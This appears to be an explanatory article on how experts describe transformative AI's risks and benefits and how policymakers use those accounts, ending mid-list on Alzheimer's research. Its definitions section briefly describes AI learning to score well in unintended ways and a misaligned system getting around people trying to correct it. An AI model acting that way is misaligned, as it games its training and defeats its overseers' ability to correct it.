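# How experts describe the risks and benefits of transformative AI, and how policymakers use their accounts

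## What these accounts are and how policymakers can use them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Since 2024, company leaders, forecasters, academics and government-appointed panels have published long accounts of what such AI could bring, from cures for major diseases to human extinction. Legislators, officials and international bodies have cited several of these accounts. Their effect on decisions is harder to establish, because officials rarely work from a single document and often cannot say where an idea came from.

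### The terms

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky meant AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines transformative AI by its effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to levels of ability. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, draws this contrast explicitly.

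Transformative effects are hard to define in advance. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from clear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Open Philanthropy itself reported that most newcomers misread the phrase, partly because it sounds like "4th industrial revolution". Forecasters therefore often use something measurable instead. One common choice, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. If the world economy were growing at 3 percent a year, growth would rise to 30 percent, and output would double in under three years instead of about 23. Some economists set a higher bar. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that can, unaided, do every economically valuable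 task better than humans.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary in how much they require. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, without specifying what counts as "most". A rival term from expert surveys, high-level machine intelligence, requires only that a system do most human professions as well as a typical person. AGI need not be transformative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that its effects may be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. AI could also be transformative without being AGI. An AI that did everything human scientists do in developing new technologies would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI even if it did legal work poorly.

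Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone for days or weeks. It also runs in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies matters as much as their intelligence, because a million copies running at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* defines it more strictly, as AI that exceeds what whole groups of people can do together.

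Four other ideas recur in nearly every account. *Scaling laws* describe how models improve predictably as they are trained with more computing power and data. In the early measurements, each tenfold increase in computing power cut a language model's prediction error by a roughly constant fraction. Amodei, who was among the first to document the pattern, along with other founders of Anthropic, describes it more broadly as predictable gains in nearly every measurable cognitive skill. Forecasts depend on this broader claim, but it is less certain because people cannot predict from a small fall in prediction error which new skill will appear or when.

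*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing out its goals, so it can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A misaligned system would cause this only if it also had enough ability or access to get around the people trying to correct it.

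*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI. It ranges from AI helping people with code and experiments, as it does today, to a loop with no human involvement. Much of the disagreement about timing is over whether each gain would speed up the next, or whether the need for chips, experiments and factories would limit the pace.

As of December 2026, AI partly meets some of these definitions. The strongest models work as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous unsolved theorems, an ability Amodei included in his definition of powerful AI. AI also writes most of the leading developers' code, but people still direct much of the research, and methods for aligning and monitoring AI remain imperfect. AI has changed the economy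 less. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, from September 2026, calls the economic impact so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and states that the transformation has not yet occurred.

### The short statements of 2023

The long accounts followed a year in which experts tried to get attention with very short ones. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would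 make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nine days later the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

The letter proposed new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. But it did not explain how or when the next models would cause the harms it listed, how anyone would verify a pause, or what evidence would justify ending one.

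The signatures did not fill those gaps. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed while disagreeing with "almost every line". Many wanted to give cautious companies some cover, or to alert regulators and the public. The sample is small and self-selected, so the proportions mean little, but it does show that a signature was poor evidence of what the signatory believed. In a shorter version in Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec report that the experts had no clear proposals for AI's future and differed on how much regulation would be wise.

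Two months later another nonprofit cut the message to a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, the signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center kept the statement short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message", and that 22 words could unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies. More than 350 people signed, but a statement that short gave legislators no guidance on what to do. Roose also noted that researchers sometimes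 stopped short of explaining how AI would cause disruption on such a scale.

Governments met to discuss the subject at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government (2023) reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They set no limits on those models and left each country free to choose its own approach.

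The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) left the more demanding proposals to later summits. Participants had suggested that voluntary commitments should eventually become law, that governments should test models during training as well as afterward, and that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. But some countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. The summit also backed a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

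Each of these texts won broad agreement by leaving out the mechanism, the timetable or the remedy. A policymaker deciding whether and how soon to regulate needs all three, and the longer accounts try to supply them. Amodei begins his discussion of risk by specifying the level of AI he means, which a one-sentence statement has no room to do. However, in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) judged Amodei's 38-page essay probably too long for a popular audience. He also worried that people who read only excerpts would apply its warnings about powerful AI to ordinary software.

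### Four kinds of document

A company leader's essay receives the least outside checking. The author may ask colleagues and friends for comments, but no referee or editor can insist on a correction before the essay appears on a personal website. The author has seen unreleased models and knows the company's plans, but also has a large and obvious stake in its success. Frazier advises policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously while remembering that he has "significant skin in the game", given Anthropic's rising value. It is less clear which way that interest biases the author. A warning may invite regulation that costs the company money, but it also advertises the power of the product and may favour rules that a large company can meet more easily than a small one. Amodei says laws that exempt companies below $500 million in annual revenue protect smaller firms, but Frazier points out that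 startups dispute that the exemptions spare them.

Independent forecasters, some of them former employees of AI companies, write most of the dated scenarios. A scenario is a story of the future with months or years attached, sometimes with a quantitative model behind it. The forecasters choose who comments on the drafts, and nobody has to approve the result. The main check comes later, when readers can compare the story with events. The dates make a scenario easier to prove wrong than an essay's prediction that something will happen "soon", although a vivid story can also persuade people of a sequence of events in which every step is uncertain. The forecasters risk their reputation for accuracy, and organisations that depend on donations also have an interest in attracting attention.

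Scholarly arguments and books receive different amounts of outside review, which may not be obvious from their appearance. Journals send manuscripts to anonymous specialists, but an online preprint or an essay on an institute's website may have had no such review, and commercial publishers edit books but don't usually send them for peer review. The longer version of Struckman and Kupiec's study, for example, opens with a disclaimer that it has not been peer reviewed. Academics seldom own a share of an AI company, but they have earlier positions to defend, and an author who also runs a campaigning organisation wants the book to persuade people.

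A government or group of governments picks the chair of a commissioned assessment and sets its question. The UK's science department asked Bengio to lead the writing group for the report agreed at Bletchley, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. This process involves far more scrutiny than any essay gets, but it does not make the writers neutral. Bengio, for example, had signed the extinction statement five months earlier. Governments also want findings they can all accept, which gives the writers a reason to record disagreements instead of settling them and to avoid recommendations.

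### How officials use research

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of public policy, spent years studying how officials use research. For *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), she and her colleagues asked 155 senior people in American mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science in their jobs. Eleven percent said never, and 22 percent said not consciously. Another 10 percent said yes but could not describe how, and 50 percent described only general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Despite questioning that Weiss describes as "verging on nagging", only 7 percent named specific uses.

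Weiss found that research findings and ideas "creep" into officials' background knowledge, so she did not conclude that officials ignored research. Many policies build up, or "accrete", through small steps in many offices, with no single moment of decision at which anyone could consult a study.

In a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. The ones that matter most here fall into three broader types. In *instrumental use*, a policymaker bases a specific decision or legal text on a document. This is Weiss's problem-solving model, in which a study helps to choose the means to an agreed goal. In *conceptual use*, which is Weiss's enlightenment model, concepts spread through informed circles and change how people see an issue. In *symbolic use*, a policymaker cites a document to support or attack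 a position already held. This type combines Weiss's political and tactical models, in which research serves as ammunition or as a way to deflect criticism.

The interviews include an example of each kind of use. A federal official described an instrumental use, in which the agency put less emphasis on inpatient care because data showed that most alcoholics could be treated as outpatients. A psychiatrist recalled an article in *Science* on diagnostic labels and had come to see that labelling is sometimes not in the patient's interest. No particular decision followed, so the use was conceptual. Another official wanted figures to show budget reviewers that spending in the field paid off, which was a symbolic use because the official already wanted the money. One person can use research in all of these ways over time. An interviewee described reading studies to clarify a position before taking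 it, and later looking for more articles to defend it.

Instrumental use leaves the best evidence. A statute or official report may name the document and adopt a threshold, definition or procedure from it, and earlier drafts may lack that provision. An official's testimony that the decision would have gone differently without the document is even stronger evidence. Instrumental use is probably rare. Weiss listed the conditions under which a commissioned study directly settles a decision. They include clear findings that arrive while officials are working on the question and do not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called the full combination an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances".

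Conceptual use is probably more common and is harder to prove. The best sign is a change in how one person talks about AI, as when a legislator who used to discuss it only as a matter of privacy or jobs begins to talk about loss of control and credits a book or report. Without that credit, the new vocabulary shows only that the ideas were in circulation. Research can also influence policymakers who don't cite it, as it did the 22 percent who absorbed research without consciously using it. Evidence of symbolic use comes from a record of the policymaker's position *before* the document appeared. If the position was the same and the policymaker cites only the helpful passages, the document probably served to support a view they already held, though it may still have helped to win a vote.

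Timing alone doesn't show that an account influenced policy. In March 2023, the pause letter demanded safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and in November, participants at the Bletchley summit discussed a similar idea, making developers prove that models were safe. Between the two, the heads of three leading AI companies met President Biden, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for regulation, the extinction statement appeared, and millions of people started using chatbots. Any of these could have influenced governments, and the spread of chatbots could have led to both the letter and the summit. The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither the letter nor the statement. The letter may well have influenced the summit, but showing that would take a draft, meeting minutes or testimony from someone who was there.

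## Situational Awareness: the case for a national AGI project

The first of the long accounts came from the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, soon after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He had graduated from Columbia University at nineteen and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI saw as leaking sensitive information. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blogger's audit of the forecasts, adds that Aschenbrenner had also sent the board a memo about security.

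Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that the US government would end up running the effort. The news site Axios (2024) warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection", but found the essays a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another. He explained the projection in enough detail for readers to redo the calculation.

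### The forecast, step by step

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year for 15 years. That was about five times as fast as Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips. Most of the growth came from companies spending more money.

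Better algorithms added about as much again. Each year a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power needed the year before. The best evidence for this rate comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. The evidence for language models is weaker, partly because the leading companies no longer publish their efficiency gains.

Multiplying computing power by the gain from algorithms gives *effective compute*. Orders of magnitude add where the underlying factors multiply, so the two rates together make one order of magnitude, or a tenfold increase, each year. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, which Aschenbrenner treats as four years, the sum is:

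(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase

His own best guess was higher, at about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. The extra factor of ten came from computing power. He thought a hundredfold increase in computing power was very likely by the end of 2027, with a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and a thousandfold increase was plausible, with a cluster costing over $100 billion. Algorithms contributed another hundredfold, so the total would reach 100,000-fold only with the more expensive cluster.

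Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on the scale-up from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he puts at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He expects another jump of the same size, so a gain of four orders of magnitude would fall short of his range. The table counts from the end of 2023 and shows when growth would reach each total, first at the essay's rates and then with one rate halved.

| Growth per year, in orders of magnitude | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
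|---|---|---|
| Headline rates: 0.5 computing power + 0.5 algorithms | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Headline rates with either one halved: 0.75 in total | Spring 2029 | Late summer 2030 |
| Best guess: 0.75 computing power + 0.5 algorithms | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Best guess with computing power halved: 0.375 + 0.5 | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

Halving one rate therefore delays AGI by between 16 and 21 months, which is not much for a forecast of this kind. The delay is longer if AGI needs more than another GPT-4-sized jump. If it needs seven orders of magnitude, the forecast date is the end of 2030 at the headline rates and spring 2033 with one of them halved. But Aschenbrenner expects the rates to no longer apply by then. He thinks growth will slow sharply after the early 2030s, because nobody could afford clusters much larger than a trillion dollars and chips would already be fully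 specialised for AI. If this decade's scale-up does not produce AGI, he writes, it "might be a long way out".

The third source of progress is turning chatbots into agents, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling" because it removes obvious handicaps. He leaves it out of the total because it has no agreed scale. A model does better at mathematics if it can work through the steps before answering, and better at programming if it can run its code. He cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found that such techniques were typically worth a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in effective compute, or about 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. With the same underlying model, GPT-4's success rate on one set of tasks for agents rose from 5 percent in raw form to 20 percent at release and nearly 40 percent a year later.

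He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of human thought. Extrapolating from experiments with the board game Hex, he suggested that 10,000 times more thinking might improve a model's performance as much as about 1,000 times more training.

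The last step in the argument converts effective compute into ability. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he infers that another jump of that size should produce something like an expert. He admits that the comparison is flawed, yet the argument depends on it more than on the arithmetic. Researchers can estimate how much computing power went into a model, but nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate a smart high-school student from a working scientist.

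### From automated research to a government project

He defines AGI as a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, even if robotics and the professions lag behind. He thinks automating research is enough because it would speed up AI progress. A company with one automated researcher can run millions of copies, and he finds it plausible that they would compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a 100,000-fold gain, so AI would make another jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to AGI within a year, without new chips. This feedback loop is called the *intelligence explosion*, and it also drives the AI 2027 scenario.

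The usual objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner replies that they would waste less computing power by choosing better experiments and making fewer mistakes. This is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for some speedup than for a tenfold one. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding researchers does little after a certain point.

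Aschenbrenner's political argument assumes that the intelligence explosion will happen. He argues that a country that reached superintelligence even a year or two before its rivals could gain a decisive military advantage. He considers the American lead fragile because China could steal a trained model or the ideas needed to build one. Theft would also harm safety by narrowing that lead, because a country can pause to fix an alignment problem only when it is comfortably ahead.

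Aschenbrenner concludes that private companies cannot be left in charge. "They're startups", he told an interviewer, and not fit to handle weapons of mass destruction. He expects the leading labs to join a national project by 2027 or 2028, more or less voluntarily. Dubach lists the plan's other elements: trillions of dollars from Congress, a core research team working inside a facility built for classified material, and an alliance of democracies, an idea that Amodei also put forward. Aschenbrenner says he almost never favours heavy government involvement in technology, but he makes an exception for AGI because he classes it as a weapon. He thinks existing institutions, with their courts and chain of command, are safer than rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI's board had used its power under such rules to fire the chief executive in November 2023, then took him back within five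 days.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's predicted date for AGI is still a year away. Today's agents are much closer to his "drop-in remote worker" than to the chatbots of 2024. They fall short of his definition of AGI as long as people still direct much of the AI research, and there is no sign yet that the field is making a decade's progress in a year.

Aschenbrenner was right about thinking time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Dubach counts this as foresight, though Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only five months before o1's release and may have known more than he could infer from trend lines. He also expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score was then about 60 percent, and by May 2026 it was above 94 percent.

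The spending forecasts have held up best. Dubach points to Stargate, a four-year plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion, and to a Meta data centre designed to draw 7.5 gigawatts, for which the company ordered ten gas plants. Aschenbrenner had argued that electricity would limit construction more than chips would, and waits for large gas turbines have since reached six years. Many of these figures describe plans, and a careful reader of chipmakers' investor presentations could have predicted many of them, but few people combined them all in a single dated forecast.

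Lab security has changed much less. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard their work as closely as the Air Force guards the B-21 bomber, and no leading lab does. A year after his essay, the consultancy Gladstone AI still considered it likely that foreign powers had penetrated the labs (*America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025). DeepSeek's progress also suggested that secrecy would protect less than he had hoped, because rivals can learn a great deal from published papers and finished products.

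Aschenbrenner has mostly been wrong so far about the government's role. He predicted that the labs would merge and that Congress would approve trillions of dollars in spending, but neither has happened. He also expected tighter export controls, but the Trump administration scrapped one major rule in May 2025 and announced that December that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. He had asked rhetorically whether anyone would have built the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but in November 2025 the administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia. By December 2026 the federal government had more say over the release of new models, but the leading labs were still competing private companies.

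Dubach concludes that the method works better for computing and energy than for politics, where decisions follow less regular processes. The predictions that failed are also the ones that matter most for policy. Aschenbrenner assumed that officials would start a national project once they saw the trend lines. They have now watched those trends continue for more than two years and have chosen contracts and chip sales instead.

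### The Commission's recommendation and other readers

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for something close to what Aschenbrenner had described. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The commission can recommend laws but cannot make policy. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which gives a programme first claim on suppliers' output. All 12 members voted for the report.

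The recommendation does not credit the essay and has no endnote in the chapter where it appears, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter discusses Chinese chips, cloud services and subsidies at length but does not make a case for racing to AGI. The definition of AGI also looks hurried. It requires systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

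Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said of the proposal that he had "put this idea on the table", and that he had urged colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time (Axios, 2025). He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave Reuters a similar reason, saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but there is no record of instrumental use. The Commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before the essay appeared, and its report was current to 11 October. If the idea entered the discussion between June and October, Kuiken or his colleagues could easily have taken it from Aschenbrenner, whose work was circulating widely. They could equally have taken it from the Manhattan Project, which American politicians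 have invoked for decades when they want a large research programme. Aschenbrenner also made locked-down labs central to his plan and wanted a lead partly to buy time for safety work, whereas the recommendation mentions neither lab security nor alignment. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one.

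Congress has not funded the programme. Kuiken kept making the case, telling an audience in May 2025 that China was probably hiding its best work "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). Researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission have since turned to a different concern. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but argues that China could build a lasting advantage from factory data and freely available models, even if the United States succeeds in restricting its access to computing power for training. A crash programme to reach AGI first would do little to prevent that advantage.

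There is little other public evidence that people in Washington read the essay. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, when she held no office. Gladstone AI's report links to her post, the essay and the Commission's recommendation in successive footnotes, which shows that the three were being cited as evidence of one trend. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up science with AI. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but that comparison had been in circulation for over a year, and the order does not set up anything like a merged AGI lab.

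### Three objections

Two months after the essay appeared, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected in Lawfare that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that "demand further scrutiny". The assumption most open to doubt in 2024 was that there would be enough training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a commonly used collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text in training stops helping after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner conceded all this in the essay and said there was "a very real chance things stall out". He answered that companies would find ways for models to learn more from less data, by practising on problems as a student does.

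Later developments support him on this point, since reasoning models learn partly through that kind of practice. It is still unclear whether each further tenfold increase in inputs will add as much ability as the last, or whether skill at well-defined tasks will develop into the judgement needed to run a research programme. A reader can accept the trend in inputs and still expect AGI several years later than he did.

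The second objection is that talk of a race could start one. Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI, but the Commission's report contained no evidence for it. China's national AI plan of 2017 set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, but described it mostly in terms of industry and economic growth. If Chinese leaders had not yet decided to pursue AGI, an American crash programme would give them a strong reason to. Critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians justified a military build-up by pointing to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

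Aschenbrenner replies that both governments will come to take superintelligence seriously whatever the United States does, so it is better to start early. Kuiken replies that Washington should not wait for its intelligence agencies to confirm that China is ahead. DeepSeek's R1, released two months after the Commission's report, made complacency harder to defend, though a capable Chinese company is not the same as a state project. Kuiken's rule has a flaw, which is that no finding could count against it. If officials assume that China's best work is always hidden, then weak Chinese models and strong ones both support spending more. This objection applies most strongly to publicly declaring a race, and much less to protecting labs from theft, which threatens nobody.

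A third complaint is that Aschenbrenner stood to gain if readers came to share his view, because he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. He told an interviewer that if markets priced in AGI overnight, an investor could "maybe make 100x". Dubach suggests that the fund is also a hedge, letting him profit privately before the government steps in. In his defence, Aschenbrenner says he gave up close to a million dollars in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement limiting what he could say about the company. His concern about security also predates the fund. The conflict of interest matters most for his forecasts about spending on chips and power, because investors who believe them can push up prices, but those forecasts are also the easiest for outsiders to check and have proved the most accurate. The conflict is of little help to a policymaker deciding whether to create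 a national project.

Gladstone AI took the idea of a national project seriously but warned that building one with parts from existing supply chains could place Chinese-made back doors inside the country's most sensitive data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, longer than Aschenbrenner's timetable allows.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the threat of sabotage

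The main rival argument about security came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, but disagree with him about what other countries would do while the United States built it.

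China would have reason to stop an American AGI project before it finished, because either success or failure could threaten China's survival. If the project succeeded, China would be at the mercy of a rival with overwhelming power, and if the Americans lost control of the system, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and if those fail, to attack power plants or the data centres themselves. Secrecy would not prevent this, because a cluster large enough for the job uses too much electricity and gives off too much heat to hide.

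They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage a bid for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that governments state in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection. They also propose controls on chips to keep the technology from terrorists, and investment in domestic manufacturing so that the United States does not depend on Taiwan.

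The argument is strong as a warning about a national project. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would be an ideal target, and a government that announced a race would remove any doubt about what the cluster was for. He anticipated attacks on data centres and wanted the United States to deter them with the threat of nuclear retaliation. That threat might deter missile strikes, but it is hardly credible against a cyberattack that corrupts a training run and that nobody can trace with confidence.

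MAIM is less convincing as a stable arrangement. Under mutual assured destruction, a country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can strike back afterwards. Under MAIM, it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, at a moment that is hard to identify. Satellite images of a data centre don't show whether a better algorithm has made the existing chips ten times as useful, or whether automated researchers have begun to improve their own successors. A country may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts on suspicion.

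Sabotage may also achieve too little. Dubach observes that the nuclear analogy fails because states could control uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without limit. An attack could destroy one building and leave copies of the model intact in three others. The threat of sabotage would then delay a project by only months, and it would encourage the builders to spread out and bury their computers, making the next attack harder and inspections less informative.

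No government has yet created the kind of project Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind, so their central prediction is untested. Competing companies are developing advanced AI instead, and the paper's red line is hard to apply to them. Beijing would have to decide whether a private lab's next training run was a step toward a commercial product or part of an American bid for dominance, something the lab's managers might not know themselves.

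## Machines of Loving Grace and Altman's essays: the case for the benefits

Aschenbrenner and his main critics treated superintelligence chiefly as a source of military power. Over the same period, the heads of two companies trying to build it wrote about its other possible benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted *The Intelligence Age* on his website in September 2024, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much longer essay, followed in October. Altman published a second essay on the subject, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025.

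Amodei had said little about the benefits of AI before "Machines of Loving Grace". He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depended on what people did. He also worried that a company's praise for its own technology would sound like propaganda. The essay describes the world "if everything goes right", so each forecast assumes that powerful AI arrives and that nobody loses control of it or causes a catastrophe with it.

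### Marginal returns to intelligence

The forecasts in "Machines of Loving Grace" cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. Such a system has no body, but it can use a computer to order materials, direct experiments and operate laboratory equipment. Millions of copies of it can work separately or as a team, and Amodei calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

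To estimate what those geniuses could achieve, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. He applies the idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

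Amodei lists five limits on what greater intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can start. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between competing theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, such as nuclear power. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

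Several of these limits loosen with time. AI might develop a cell test that replaces an animal test, or help build a larger particle accelerator. Amodei expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks at first and gradually find ways around them. For the same reason, he expects less from recursive self-improvement than Aschenbrenner does. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that the outside world will still limit how much the extra intelligence achieves.

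### How a century of biology could fit into a decade

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

He then argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than slow experiments do, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once. He concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5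 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

The claim about talent is the weakest step in the argument. Scientists who make repeated discoveries may be unusually gifted, but they also tend to have the best laboratories. The CRISPR delay looks like a failure of imagination in hindsight, but bacteria have many other odd features that led to nothing useful, and somebody would have had to test those too.

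A tenfold speedup also requires keeping waiting time short. Suppose a chain of discoveries would take people 50 years, including ten years of waiting for cells, animals and patients. An AI that did everything else instantly would still need ten years, so to finish in five it would also have to halve the waiting. Running many chains in parallel produces more discoveries but doesn't shorten any one chain.

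Alzheimer's disease, which Amodei expects AI to make preventable, shows where the time could go:

1. **Finding the cause.** Researchers know that a protein called beta-amyloid is somehow involved, but not how. Amodei thinks better measurement tools would settle the question. AI could save the most time here, possibly decades.
2. **Designing a drug.** Much of this is computer work, and AI can compare many candidates at once.
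3. **Testing it on cells and animals.** Cultures take days or weeks and animal studies take months or more. AI can choose better experiments and run more of them side by side, but it cannot make a mouse age faster.
4. **Testing it on people.** Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough.

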